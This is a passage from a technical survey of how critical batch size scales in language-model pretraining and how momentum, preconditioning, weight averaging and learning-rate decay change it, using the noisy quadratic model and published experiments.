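Larger language models usually train on more text, so either change could explain why the critical batch size grows with the model. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the two. They trained transformers of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text with Adam, and defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which training takes 20% more steps than under perfect scaling. This threshold is stricter than that of McCandlish and colleagues, because on the hyperbola, the batch size that uses 20% more data than the minimum is a fifth of N_min/S_min.

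When data grew in proportion to the model, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47 power of the parameter count. The growth almost vanished when every model trained to the loss that it could reach on about 3 billion tokens. The exponent fell to 0.087, so a model eight times larger could use a batch only 20% larger. In the opposite experiment, a 302-million-parameter model trained to five targets, which corresponded to between 0.28 and 4 times the standard amount of data. Its critical batch size rose with the data, roughly as

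critical batch size = 22.91 × N^0.47,

with both the batch size and N in tokens. Doubling the data raises the critical batch size by about 39%.

This is consistent with the result on dataset size from Shallue and colleagues, who varied the number of distinct examples while aiming for a similar error. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues instead lengthened a single pass over fresh text and lowered the target loss as they did so. The critical batch size also rises in the noisy quadratic model when the target loss falls.

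Results on model size are harder to reconcile. McCandlish and colleagues found earlier that, in LSTMs, the noise scale was independent of model size at equal loss, and that larger models had larger noise scales after training on the same amount of data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues measured critical batch sizes directly and found them nearly equal across model sizes after training on the same amount of data. The direct measurement is the better guide for transformers.

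### A least-squares explanation

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues explain the model-size half of their result using theory showing that suitably scaled networks train almost identically once they are wide enough. The networks' critical batch sizes must therefore also stop changing as width increases further.

For data size, they analyze linear regression with SGD, using the average of all the parameter values along the run. Suppose the curvatures fall as i^(−a) and direction i holds a share of the initial excess loss proportional to i^(−b). The argument has three steps:

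- After N examples, SGD has learned roughly the directions with curvature above B/(ηN). There are about k = (ηN/B)^(1/a) of them.
- The directions not yet learned hold a loss proportional to k^(1−b), while noise in the learned directions adds a loss proportional to k/N. The sum is smallest when the two are of similar size, at k ≈ N^(1/b).
- That value of k requires η/B to shrink as N^(a/b − 1). Keeping η at its largest stable value and growing B instead gives the fewest steps, so the critical batch size grows as N^(1 − a/b).

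This formula holds for b between a and 2a + 1. Above that range, the exponent stops rising with b. If b ≤ a, even a batch size of one leaves too few steps to learn enough directions, and the critical batch size is one.

An exponent of 0.47 would require b to be about 1.9 times a. The theory can therefore fit the measured growth, but predicting the exponent requires independent measurements of a and b.

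### Fitted loss curves

Most language-model runs lower the learning rate towards the end, so the loss halfway through a long run differs from what a shorter run with its own decay would have reached. This complicates the measurement. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, solved the problem by training at several data sizes for each batch size and fitting a curve of final loss against data. They used the curves to find how much data each batch size needs to reach a given loss, then fitted the hyperbola of McCandlish and colleagues to those amounts. Their models ranged from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters.

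The critical batch size grew as about the square root of the amount of data, regardless of model size. This exponent of about 0.5 is close to the other group's 0.47, although the two groups used different architectures, datasets, learning-rate schedules and definitions of the critical size. Bergsma and colleagues found that no single power law in either the loss or total computation fitted models of all sizes.

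The hyperbola fitted well except at very small batches. It implies that the smallest batch always needs the least data, which is true in the 1/i problem but was not true for a 610-million-parameter model with tuned weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters). That model reached a loss of 2.563 with batches of 252 sequences, lower than the 2.579 it reached with 63 or the 2.592 with 1,008. Bergsma and colleagues define the optimal batch size as the one that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of data. It grew as roughly the 0.4 power of the data, more slowly than the critical batch size.

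### Branching from a checkpoint

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at a given point in training. They started several training branches from each of a set of checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In each branch they multiplied the batch size by a factor k and the learning rate by √k, then trained on 2 billion more tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size whose final loss was within 0.01 of the final loss at every smaller batch size.

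In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly, and levelled off around 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens. For a run of 600 billion tokens, the formula of Zhang, Morwani and colleagues gives about 8 million tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of about two, which is good agreement for such different methods.

Merrill and colleagues found that the simple noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the branching measurement in both models, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. They point out that its derivation assumes SGD and equal curvatures, whereas language models are trained with Adam and have very unequal curvatures. They did not test which assumption causes the gap.

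The branching method assumes that a batch size that keeps up for 2 billion tokens will keep up for the rest of the run. A larger batch that slows progress only along flat directions might take longer than that to fall behind. The tolerance of 0.01 was also arbitrary, as Merrill and colleagues acknowledge. These weaknesses could change the measured size by some factor, but are very unlikely to change it by several orders of magnitude.

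### Batch sizes in recent language models

Engineers already use the measured laws to choose batch sizes. For training runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) calculates 22.91 × N^0.47, where N is the number of training tokens, then subtracts 20% for safety and rounds down to a power of two. Before the subtraction, the formula gives a batch size of about 0.4 million tokens for the shortest run and 4 million for the longest.

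A sweep in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) shows that the loss can barely change with batch size below the critical size. With 10.4 billion training tokens and a tuned learning rate, the best losses for batches of 256K, 512K and 1M tokens differed by at most 0.001, and the loss at 2M was within 0.004 of them. The formula gives a critical size of about 1.2 million tokens. The best learning rate grew as B^0.56, close to the square-root rule.

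Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted the optimal batch size using a grid of learning rates, batch sizes, model sizes and data sizes of up to 300 billion tokens. The optimal batch size grew as the 0.46 power of the number of training tokens and the 0.145 power of the parameter count. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit, the predicted batch sizes were off by 22% on average. Data size thus remains the main factor, but unlike Bergsma and colleagues, they also found a weak effect of model size.

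### The effect of the learning-rate schedule

Many recent runs use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate over a short warmup, holds it constant for most of training and lowers it at the end. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hyperbola does not hold during the constant phase. The experiments trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with batches of 64K to 7.5M tokens. Small batches reached high losses with less data than large batches did, but this reversed at low losses. Each target loss also had a minimum batch size, below which training would not reach it. Both this minimum and the optimal batch size rose as the target loss fell.

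The noisy quadratic behaves the same way if the learning rate stays fixed as the batch size changes, and Zhou and colleagues used a rate of 0.0006 throughout. In the earlier one-direction problem with η = 0.04, a batch size of 1 reaches a loss of 0.1 after 21 examples and a batch size of 2 after 42, but only the larger batch reaches 0.01. The hyperbola describes runs with a learning rate tuned to each batch size, so these experiments show that it does not extend to a shared constant rate, but they do not refute it for tuned runs.

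Ajroldi and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate at the end of training generally helped most in runs with small batches and high learning rates. A possible explanation from the quadratic model is that those runs have the highest steady-state risk, which the decay removes. Losses measured before the decay therefore make small batches look worse than they will be at the end.

### Growing the batch instead of lowering the learning rate

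The argument behind the linear scaling rule also applies when η or B changes during training. For small ηh, the expected loss after a given number of examples depends on η and B only through η/B, so doubling B reduces the noise as much as halving η does, and takes half as many steps.

Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *Seesaw*, proved a version of this for SGD on linear regression with noisy labels. They compared two runs that use the same number of examples in each stage. One run halves the learning rate from stage to stage, and the other doubles the batch size instead. The final excess losses of the two runs agree up to a constant factor.

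The trade-off between learning rate η and batch size B is different for Adam. Meterez, Morwani and colleagues analyze a simplified stand-in for Adam, in which SGD divides each gradient by its typical length. When noise dominates, that length falls as 1/√B, so the effective learning rate is proportional to η√B and the noise level to η/√B. Dividing η by √2 and doubling B therefore halves the noise level and leaves the effective rate unchanged. Quadrupling B at fixed η also halves the noise level, but it doubles the effective rate. Repeated increases of this kind would push the effective rate past the stability limit.

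Their method, Seesaw, therefore divides η by √2 and doubles B wherever an ordinary schedule would halve η. They trained models of 150, 300 and 600 million parameters with AdamW, comparing Seesaw with cosine decay, a common schedule that lowers the learning rate smoothly. With batches of 512 sequences, the 600-million-parameter model ended at a loss of 2.694 with Seesaw and 2.699 with cosine decay. Seesaw took about 36% fewer steps, which matches the theoretical limit of 1 − 2/π for a batch size that grows in inverse proportion to the cosine curve.

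The critical batch size rises early in training, which is another reason to grow the batch then. McCandlish and colleagues tried this on SVHN, setting the batch size proportional to the square root of the noise scale. Their theory predicted a saving of only about 4%, and the measured benefit was modest, though sometimes larger than predicted.

Merrill and colleagues used their branching measurements to plan a longer test on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. They started with 1,024 sequences per batch, doubled the batch size to 2,048 after 168 billion tokens and to 4,096 after 503 billion, and multiplied the learning rate by √2 at each doubling. The table gives the loss after 608 billion tokens and after a further 50 billion, during which the learning rate fell to zero.

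| Batch size | Loss before final decay | Loss after final decay | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0% |
| 1,024 rising to 4,096 | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 43% |
| 4,096 throughout | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 75% |

Growing the batch took 43% fewer steps without raising the training loss, although the small-batch run did slightly better on question-answering tasks. The results are weaker evidence that a large batch does harm early in training, since using 4,096 sequences from the start raised the final loss by only 0.002 over the small-batch run.

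Unlike Seesaw, this schedule raises the learning rate along with the batch size, so it speeds up training without lowering the noise level. Meterez, Morwani and colleagues argue that repeating such increases would eventually make training unstable, though Merrill and colleagues made only two increases.

Zhou and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant and raised the batch size from 2M to 6M tokens in stages. Training loss stayed below that of a run with a fixed batch size of 4M tokens. The fixed-batch run had no learning-rate decay at that point, so part of the advantage may come from noise reduction that a final decay would also have given that run.

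The exchange stops working beyond the critical batch size. With 150 million parameters and batches of 1,024 sequences, about four times the critical size, Seesaw reached a final loss of 3.132, compared with 3.121 for cosine decay, and the gap widened with larger batches. Meterez, Morwani and colleagues suggest a cause based on a one-dimensional quadratic without noise. If the optimizer divides the gradient by its length, every step has the same length at a fixed learning rate, and the parameter eventually jumps back and forth across the minimum. Lowering the learning rate shortens these jumps, but increasing the batch size does not.

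## When do momentum, preconditioning, averaging and learning-rate decay help?

Plain SGD with a fixed learning rate is inefficient at both ends of the batch-size range. In the 1/i example, it uses twelve times as many examples as the information bound with small batches, and takes thousands of steps on flat directions with large ones. Practitioners usually add at least one of four refinements. Momentum carries part of each update into later ones, preconditioning rescales the gradient separately in each direction, weight averaging smooths the sequence of parameter values, and learning-rate decay shrinks η as training proceeds.

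The table gives the approximate number of steps each method needs to reach a loss of 0.01 in the 1/i example. The critical batch size is again where the small-batch line meets the noiseless minimum. The decay row is based on simulations by Zhang and colleagues, and the other rows follow from the formulas below.

| Method | Steps with small batches | Steps without noise | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
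| Plain SGD, fixed η | 6.0 million/B | 6,700 | 900 |
| Momentum | 6.0 million/B | 200 | 30,000 |
| Preconditioning, p = ½ | 1.4 million/B | 80 | 17,000 |
| Preconditioning, p = 1 | 1.2 million/B | 1 | 1.2 million |
| Weight averaging | 0.9 million/B | 6,700 | 130 |
| Learning-rate decay | close to the bound of 0.5 million/B | 6,700 | roughly 100 |

### The 2019 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested most of these predictions on five architectures and four datasets. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST clothing images, three larger image classifiers (ResNet8, ResNet32 and VGG11) on CIFAR-10, and a two-layer transformer on the Billion Word text. They counted the training steps needed to reach a target accuracy or loss, usually measured on validation data.

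They tuned the learning rate and the optimizer's other settings separately for every combination of network, optimizer and batch size, and kept the fastest trial. They ran 200 trials per combination for ResNet32 and VGG11 and 100 for the other networks, not counting trials that diverged. Without separate tuning, the comparison would favour whichever optimizer and batch size the settings happened to suit.

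### Momentum

Momentum keeps a running sum m of past gradients and moves the parameters along it:

m(t+1) = μ m(t) + gradient

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η m(t+1),

where μ is between 0 and 1. Each gradient keeps pushing the parameters after the step on which it arrives. It is multiplied by η at first, then by ημ, then by ημ², and so on. The total, η/(1−μ), is the effective learning rate. At μ = 0.9 it is ten times η.

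In a direction where ηh is much smaller than (1−μ)², the parameter barely moves while a gradient delivers its push. It then makes little difference whether the push comes all at once or over many steps. The mean distance from the minimum shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ηh/(1−μ) per step, just as in plain SGD with the effective learning rate. The steady-state risk is

R = (1+μ)ηc / (2B(1−μ)(2 + 2μ − ηh)),

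which for small ηh is close to c/(4B) times the effective learning rate. This also matches plain SGD.

Momentum doesn't help at small batch sizes. It speeds up progress and raises the noise by the same factor, 1/(1−μ), and a larger η would do the same without momentum. Noise limits the effective learning rate, η/(1−μ), and that limit is the same for any combination of η and μ.

At large batch sizes, the steepest direction limits the learning rate instead, and momentum does help. Plain SGD diverges once η exceeds 2/h_1. With momentum, the limit on η is 2(1+μ)/h_1, so at μ = 0.9 the effective learning rate, η/(1−μ), can reach 38/h_1. In steep directions, the parameter overshoots the minimum, so successive gradients point in opposite directions and largely cancel in the running sum, while in flat directions they keep the same sign and add up.

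For a single direction, the distance to the minimum shrinks fastest when μ = (1 − √(ηh))², and each step then multiplies it by about √μ. In the flattest direction of the 1/i example, h = 1/10,000. With η = 1, the best μ is 0.98, and the distance shrinks by about 1% per step, compared with 0.01% without momentum. With a larger μ, the parameter oscillates around the minimum and the oscillations die out more slowly.

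All 10,000 directions must share one learning rate η and one momentum coefficient μ. With η = 3 and μ = 0.97, noiseless training reaches a loss of 0.01 in about 200 steps, compared with 6,700 without momentum. At small batch sizes B, momentum doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, and training takes 6.02 million/B steps either way. This formula gives 200 steps at a batch size of about 30,000, so momentum raises the critical batch size more than thirtyfold.

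The image and language experiments of Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern. Momentum took as many steps as plain SGD below plain SGD's critical batch size and fewer above it. Zhang and colleagues also compared the tuned learning rates on the small convolutional network and ResNet8. At small batch sizes, the best effective rate with momentum matched the best rate without it. At larger ones, the best rate for plain SGD levelled off while the effective rate with momentum kept rising, and the two separated at about the same batch size as the step counts. Shallue and colleagues had already reported the step-count pattern in 2018, so the model explained it after the fact. The learning-rate results are better evidence that the explanation is right.

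Language models behave similarly. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens with batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences, and found that momentum became crucial as the batch grew. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) reports an experiment on a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone. Tuned momentum was only slightly faster than SGD at small batch sizes. As the batch grew, the best learning rate stopped rising for SGD but kept rising for momentum.

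If the model is right, whether momentum helps depends on the learning rate, and batch size matters only because larger batches call for higher rates. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) tests this by holding the batch at 0.5 million tokens and varying the learning rate. Runs with and without momentum reached the same loss at low rates. At higher rates the runs without momentum got worse and then diverged.

### Preconditioning

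A preconditioned optimizer multiplies the gradient by a matrix P⁻¹ before each step. Zhang and colleagues studied P = H^p, where H is the Hessian and p runs from 0 (plain SGD) to 1 (full correction for curvature). Direction i then has its own learning rate, η h_i^(−p), and putting this into the formula for plain SGD gives

expected loss in direction i = (1 − ηh_i^(1−p))^(2t) × starting loss + [1 − (1 − ηh_i^(1−p))^(2t)] × R_i,

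R_i = ηc_i h_i^(−p) / (2B(2 − ηh_i^(1−p))).

The ratio of the fastest direction's convergence rate to the slowest's is now the condition number to the power 1 − p. In the 1/i example, it falls from 10,000 to 100 at p = ½ and to 1 at p = 1. Preconditioning also increases the noise, because it raises the learning rate in the flat directions, where the gradients are noisy too.

At p = 1, each step multiplies the expected error in every direction by 1 − η. With c_i = h_i, every direction also has the same steady-state risk, η/(2B(2−η)). For small η, the total over the 10,000 directions is about 2,500η/B, compared with 2.45η/B for plain SGD, so preconditioning makes the steady-state risk about a thousand times larger at the same η.

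The required learning rate falls by even more. Plain SGD needs ηt, the learning rate times the number of steps, to reach about 20,500 before the loss in the flat directions has fallen far enough. With p = 1, the whole starting loss of 4.89 shrinks at the same rate, and ηt only has to reach 4.2. In the fastest run, noise contributes 0.0089 to the target loss and initialization error contributes 0.0011. This allows η to be about 0.0000036B, so the run takes 4.2/η, or 1.18 million/B, steps.

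Preconditioning thus cuts the number of examples needed fivefold even at a batch size of 1, which momentum cannot do. Momentum raises the effective learning rate of all directions by the same factor, whereas preconditioning lowers it in steep directions relative to flat ones. In plain SGD, the 75 steepest directions produce half of the steady-state risk, while nearly all the remaining initialization error is in the flattest few thousand, so shifting learning rate from steep to flat directions lowers both.

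The gain is far greater at large batch sizes. At B = 10,000, training takes 118 steps with p = 1 and 7,300 with plain SGD. At B = 100,000, it takes 12 and 6,800. At B = 500,000, one step with η = 1 removes all the initialization error and leaves a noise loss of d/(2B) = 0.01. Training then ends, having used exactly the number of examples in the information bound. The small-batch line reaches one step only at B = 1.2 million, because it assumes a small η.

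An imperfect preconditioner keeps most of the small-batch gain but much less of the large-batch gain. With p = ½, small-batch training takes about 1.39 million/B steps, only 18% more than with p = 1, but noiseless training takes just over 80 steps instead of one. The p = ½ optimizer takes fewer steps than momentum at every batch size, yet its critical batch size is smaller, so critical batch size alone is a poor way to rank optimizers.

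No practical optimizer applies H^p exactly. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, caution that this does not correspond directly to classical preconditioning. For real optimizers, the model therefore predicts only a rough trend, that better correction for curvature allows larger batches.

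In the 2019 experiments, K-FAC had the largest critical batch size on every task. Adam generally came next, then SGD with momentum, and the differences were clearest on the transformer. Two other predictions held only some of the time:

- The model has preconditioning saving steps even at the smallest batch sizes. Adam and K-FAC each did so on some tasks but not on all.
- In simulations, momentum adds less to an optimizer that already corrects for curvature. Some of the networks showed this, but ResNet8 did not.

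When Zhang and colleagues counted steps to a target training accuracy instead of a target validation accuracy, the ResNet8 curves hardly changed. On ResNet32, the order of the optimizers stayed the same, but the gaps between them became much smaller. Training accuracy is closer to what the noisy quadratic model describes, because the model has no gap between training and test loss. Part of the apparent advantage of preconditioning on ResNet32 may therefore come from effects on generalization.

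A later experiment came closer to the p = 1 case. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 150 million parameters using the full Gauss-Newton matrix as the preconditioner. They compared this with AdamW, with Muon (which evens out the size of a weight matrix's update across its directions) and with SOAP (which runs Adam along axes taken from an estimate of the curvature). Each optimizer ran with a batch well above its critical size. Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps and SOAP in 292, while Muon took 16 times as many steps as Gauss-Newton. A version of Gauss-Newton that ignored curvature between layers took 78.

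Gauss-Newton's advantage depended on batch size much as the comparison of p = ½ with p = 1 suggests. When every run used 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed similarly with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss-Newton did better with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, which left only about 20 steps, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW stayed above 4.4.

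However, the step counts understate how long the method takes. The Gauss-Newton matrix is too large to invert, so Abreu and colleagues found each update by running Muon on a quadratic approximation of the loss, with small batches of 128 sequences. One step with a batch of 240 million tokens contains about 1,800 of these inner steps, run one after another. The experiment shows how much progress a single update can make with an accurate curvature correction, but 54 such updates take much longer than 54 ordinary steps.

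### Weight averaging

Weight averaging leaves training itself alone. Beside the parameters θ it keeps an exponential moving average,

θ̃(t+1) = γ θ̃(t) + (1−γ) θ(t+1),

and uses θ̃ as the final network. The coefficient γ is slightly below 1, and the average covers roughly the last 1/(1−γ) steps.

In steady state, θ fluctuates around the minimum, and averaging cancels part of the fluctuation. The steady-state risk becomes the value for plain SGD multiplied by

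(1−γ)(1 + (1−ηh)γ) / ((1+γ)(1 − (1−ηh)γ)).

For small ηh and γ near 1, this factor is close to (1−γ)/((1−γ) + ηh). With γ = 0.99, it is 0.09 in a direction where ηh = 0.1 and 0.91 where ηh = 0.001. In the steep direction, the parameter's position stays strongly correlated for only about ten steps, so a window of 100 steps averages over many nearly independent fluctuations. The parameter hardly moves within that window in the flat direction, so averaging removes little of the noise.

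However, the average lags behind the parameters because it includes old positions, from when they were farther from the minimum. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) identifies this lag as a problem in fine-tuning language models and proposes a correction. On the noisy quadratic, the average eventually converges as fast as the parameters if γ is below 1 − ηh_d, where h_d is the smallest curvature. A γ only slightly below that value still causes a noticeable lag.

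Averaging reduces the number of training steps by allowing a higher learning rate. In the 1/i example at small batch sizes, the best combination is a learning rate of η = 0.04B, about twelve times the best rate without averaging, and an averaging window covering roughly the last fifth of the run. This cuts training from 6.02 million/B steps to about 0.9 million/B, which is less than twice the information bound.

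At large batch sizes, there is little noise for averaging to remove, and η is already near the limit set by the steepest direction. The noiseless minimum therefore stays at 6,700 steps. Averaging lowers the critical batch size from about 900 to about 130, so training reaches the plateau with fewer examples per step. Training with averaging is at least as fast at every batch size, so the lower critical batch size is not a disadvantage here.

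Zhang and colleagues confirmed both predictions on ResNet8 and the small convolutional network. SGD with averaging reached the target training accuracy in fewer steps at small batch sizes, and the benefit shrank as the batch grew. Averaging adds negligible arithmetic, but *Through the River* (2025) points out that storing a second copy of the parameters takes memory, which can matter for large models.

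Averaging can also replace learning-rate decay, since both remove noise at the end of training. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, tested this on language models of 150 and 300 million parameters. For each model, they trained one long run at a constant learning rate and averaged its weights with a half-life of about 4% of the steps so far. They compared this run at many points with separate cosine-decay runs tuned for each length. For the smaller model, they chose the constant run's settings at 13 billion tokens and kept them fixed until 106 billion. The run's loss was never more than 0.0051 above that of the tuned cosine runs. For the larger model, the constant run had a lower loss than the cosine runs at every point compared between 26 and 106 billion tokens.

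In *SwaFlow* (2026), averaging also helped a larger model, a 3-billion-parameter language model trained without learning-rate decay. Averaging its checkpoints lowered held-out loss from 1.006 to 0.968, which shows that the constant-rate run had noise left to remove. There was no decayed run for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether averaging removed as much noise as decay would have.

### Learning-rate decay

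When the learning rate changes from step to step, the recursion for A, the mean square distance from the minimum, still holds with the current rate η(t):

A(t+1) = (1 − η(t)h)² A(t) + η(t)²c/B.

With a learning-rate schedule, the expected loss no longer has a simple closed form, but a computer can calculate it exactly by applying the recursion step by step. Each later step multiplies the noise added early in training by (1 − ηh)², so most of that noise has disappeared by the end, especially in steep directions. The noise from a high learning rate therefore raises the final loss much less if the high rate is used early than if it is used just before training stops.

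Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.01. In each, the noise variance equals the curvature and the starting loss is 0.5. With a batch size of 1, one run uses a learning rate of η = 0.1 for all 200 steps, while another uses η = 1 for the first 180 steps and η = 0.1 for the last 20.

| Steps | Cautious run | Bold run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.479 | 0.685 |
| 100 | 0.436 | 0.569 |
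| 180 | 0.375 | 0.516 |
| 200 | 0.361 | 0.049 |

The high-rate run has the higher loss at every step until its learning rate drops, because noise keeps its loss in the steep direction at 0.5. By then it has removed nearly all of the loss in the flat direction, while the low-rate run has removed only a third. Twenty steps at the lower rate then remove most of the loss in the steep direction, and the high-rate run ends with less than a seventh of the low-rate run's loss.

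Zhang and colleagues computed the best schedule for the 1/i example. They divided each run into 50 pieces with a constant learning rate in each, capped the rates at 2/h_1, and used a numerical optimizer to minimize the final risk. A binary search then found the shortest run that reached the target. In the resulting schedules, the learning rate stays high for most of training and then falls roughly exponentially, much like in schedules that practitioners had found by trial and error. The initial rate is the same for all batch sizes, but the final rate is proportional to B.

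These schedules scale perfectly at small batch sizes, where they come close to the information bound, but save no steps at large ones.

Decay and preconditioning together can reach the bound exactly. With p = 1, a batch size of 1 and η = 1/t at step t, the position after step t is the plain average of t independent measurements of the minimum. When c_i = h_i, the loss after N examples is d/(2N), which equals the bound.

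The 2019 network experiments did not compare runs with and without learning-rate decay, but the language-model experiments in *Anytime Pretraining* test the large-batch prediction. Meterez and colleagues trained the 150-million-parameter model with batches of 4,096 sequences, sixteen times its estimated critical batch size. A constant rate with averaging generally beat cosine decay on all but the shortest runs. A schedule in which η fell as 1/√t also beat cosine decay but did worse than the constant rate. These results follow from the quadratic model when there is little noise left for decay to remove and a lower rate only slows progress. The constant-rate runs used averaging, so the comparison does not show whether averaging had also become redundant.

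### Short-horizon bias

The cautious run in the two-direction example has the lower loss for 180 steps, so a tuning method based only on the current loss would choose it. Wu and colleagues named this effect short-horizon bias and found it in one-step learning rates like those of Schaul and colleagues.

One experiment compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions. Choosing the values at each step to reduce the loss most on the next step led to a final expected loss of 63.86. Keeping both values fixed led to 42.19, and optimizing the whole sequence of values for the loss after 250 steps led to 4.25. Under the optimized schedule, the loss in the 50 steepest directions hardly fell at first. After about 50 steps the learning rate began to fall, and so did that loss.

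Short-horizon bias requires both noise and unequal curvatures. Without noise, the one-step schedule matched the optimized one. If all curvatures and noise variances are equal, the problem reduces to one dimension, where the best next step for plain SGD is also best in the long run. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that very large batches or a good preconditioner might make short-horizon tuning safe, but they did not test this on networks.

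They did show the bias itself on networks. For a small network on MNIST, they tuned a decaying learning rate, η(t) = η(0)/(1 + t/5,000)^β, to minimize the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. Tuning for 100 steps gave a decay exponent β more than a hundred times larger than tuning for 20,000 steps. When both schedules ran for 20,000 steps, the one tuned for 100 steps ended with a training loss more than a thousand times higher.

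Tuning the learning rate during training also failed. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a method that looked five steps ahead quickly drove the learning rate down to tiny values. When the method used the same minibatch for all five steps, which hides the noise, the learning rates instead became so large that training was unstable.

### Plain SGD on language models

The model's small-batch predictions are hard to test on language models because few people train them with small enough batches. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter transformer on 600 million tokens with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. They used SGD without momentum, Adam, Muon and Adafactor (a version of Adam that needs less memory), and searched a dense grid of settings for each optimizer at each batch size.

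At the smallest batch sizes, all four optimizers reached similar losses. As the batch grew, every optimizer got worse and the gaps between them widened. Adam also became more sensitive to its settings. At a batch size of 1, almost any learning rate and momentum coefficient in the search range gave nearly the best loss.

Marek and colleagues' explanation of why momentum helps less at smaller batch sizes is much like the one from the noisy quadratic model. Small batches are used with small steps, which do not overshoot in steep directions, so there are no oscillations for momentum to cancel. Marek and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable toy loss that is much steeper in one variable than in the other. On this loss, momentum speeds up progress over ten low-noise steps but makes little difference over a hundred noisy ones.

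The similar losses of SGD and Adam are compatible with the noisy quadratic model, although preconditioning cuts the number of examples fivefold in the 1/i example, even at B = 1. That figure applies to a fixed learning rate, whereas these runs used cosine decay to zero. On the noisy quadratic, a good decay schedule brings plain SGD close to the information bound at small batch sizes, so preconditioning can improve it only a little. The experiment also compared losses after equal amounts of data, and a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in the data needed to reach a target. It therefore does not measure how many examples preconditioning saves.

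Two larger tests give less certain support for the same conclusion. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, plain SGD with a batch size of 1 matched AdamW with a batch size of 512. However, the AdamW run used published default settings, while SGD had the best of four learning rates. On a 124-million-parameter model, where both optimizers had tuned learning rates, SGD did slightly worse than AdamW. Adam with a batch size of 1 matched AdamW with a batch size of 512.

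Adam needed one adjustment to work with such small batches. Its running average of squared gradients normally covers a fixed number of steps, which at a batch size of 1 is very little data. Marek and colleagues kept the half-life of the average fixed in tokens by replacing its decay coefficient β_2 with β_2^(B*/B) when the batch size changes from B to B*. With this rule, small batches performed as well as larger ones in a setting where an earlier study with fixed coefficients had found them worse. Some apparent failures of small batches therefore come from incomplete tuning, whereas the model's predictions assume complete tuning.

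Very small batches remain impractical for most training. Batches of one or two sequences reduced hardware utilization by roughly 30 to 70% in these experiments, and Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy. That can be a few thousand tokens on a single device and many millions on the clusters that train the largest models. With batches of many millions of tokens, the choice of optimizer matters a great deal.

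## Why can the best optimizer change with batch size?

Dang and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers for language models changes with batch size, and used noisy quadratics to explain how this can happen. Several optimizer benchmarks rank optimizers without varying the batch size, which assumes that the best optimizer at one batch size is also the best at any other. In the 1/i example, by contrast, full preconditioning reaches the target loss in fewer steps than plain SGD at every batch size.

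### A change of winner

Dang and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on about 1.7 billion tokens at four batch sizes, using Adam, Muon, SOAP, Lion and Shampoo. Lion moves every parameter by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of an average of recent gradients. Shampoo multiplies the averaged gradient of each weight matrix on both sides by inverse roots of matrices computed from past gradients. For every optimizer and batch size, they tuned six to nine settings one at a time, keeping a change only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.002. The table gives the final validation losses.

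| Batch size (tokens) | SOAP | Shampoo | Muon | Adam | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128K | 3.254 | 3.265 | 3.266 | 3.315 | 3.318 |
| 512K | 3.276 | 3.281 | 3.277 | 3.339 | 3.391 |
| 1M | 3.297 | 3.309 | 3.311 | 3.403 | 3.445 |
| 2M | 3.383 | 3.362 | 3.366 | 3.478 | 3.556 |

SOAP leads at batch sizes up to 1M tokens, by 0.011 at 128K, 0.001 at 512K and 0.012 at 1M. At 2M it falls to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Muon and Shampoo also change places, but neither leads the other by as much as 0.004, which is not much more than the tolerance of the search.

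The switch from SOAP to Shampoo appeared in two further comparisons. In one, the optimizers kept the overall size of each weight matrix fixed instead of using weight decay. SOAP beat Shampoo by 0.0075 at a batch size of 128K, the two were almost tied at 1M, and Shampoo won by 0.0115 at 2M. The other comparison used a smaller model and reused most settings tuned at a batch size of 256K. Shampoo again overtook SOAP only at 2M.

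However, Dang and colleagues note that Vyas and colleagues reported the opposite trend in 2025: SOAP's lead over Shampoo grew as the batch size increased from 256K to 2M tokens. Vyas and colleagues used a different model and the original SOAP, whereas Dang and colleagues used a later variant, KL-SOAP. The results from Dang and colleagues are good evidence that rankings can reverse with batch size even after careful tuning, but weaker evidence that Shampoo is generally better for large batches.

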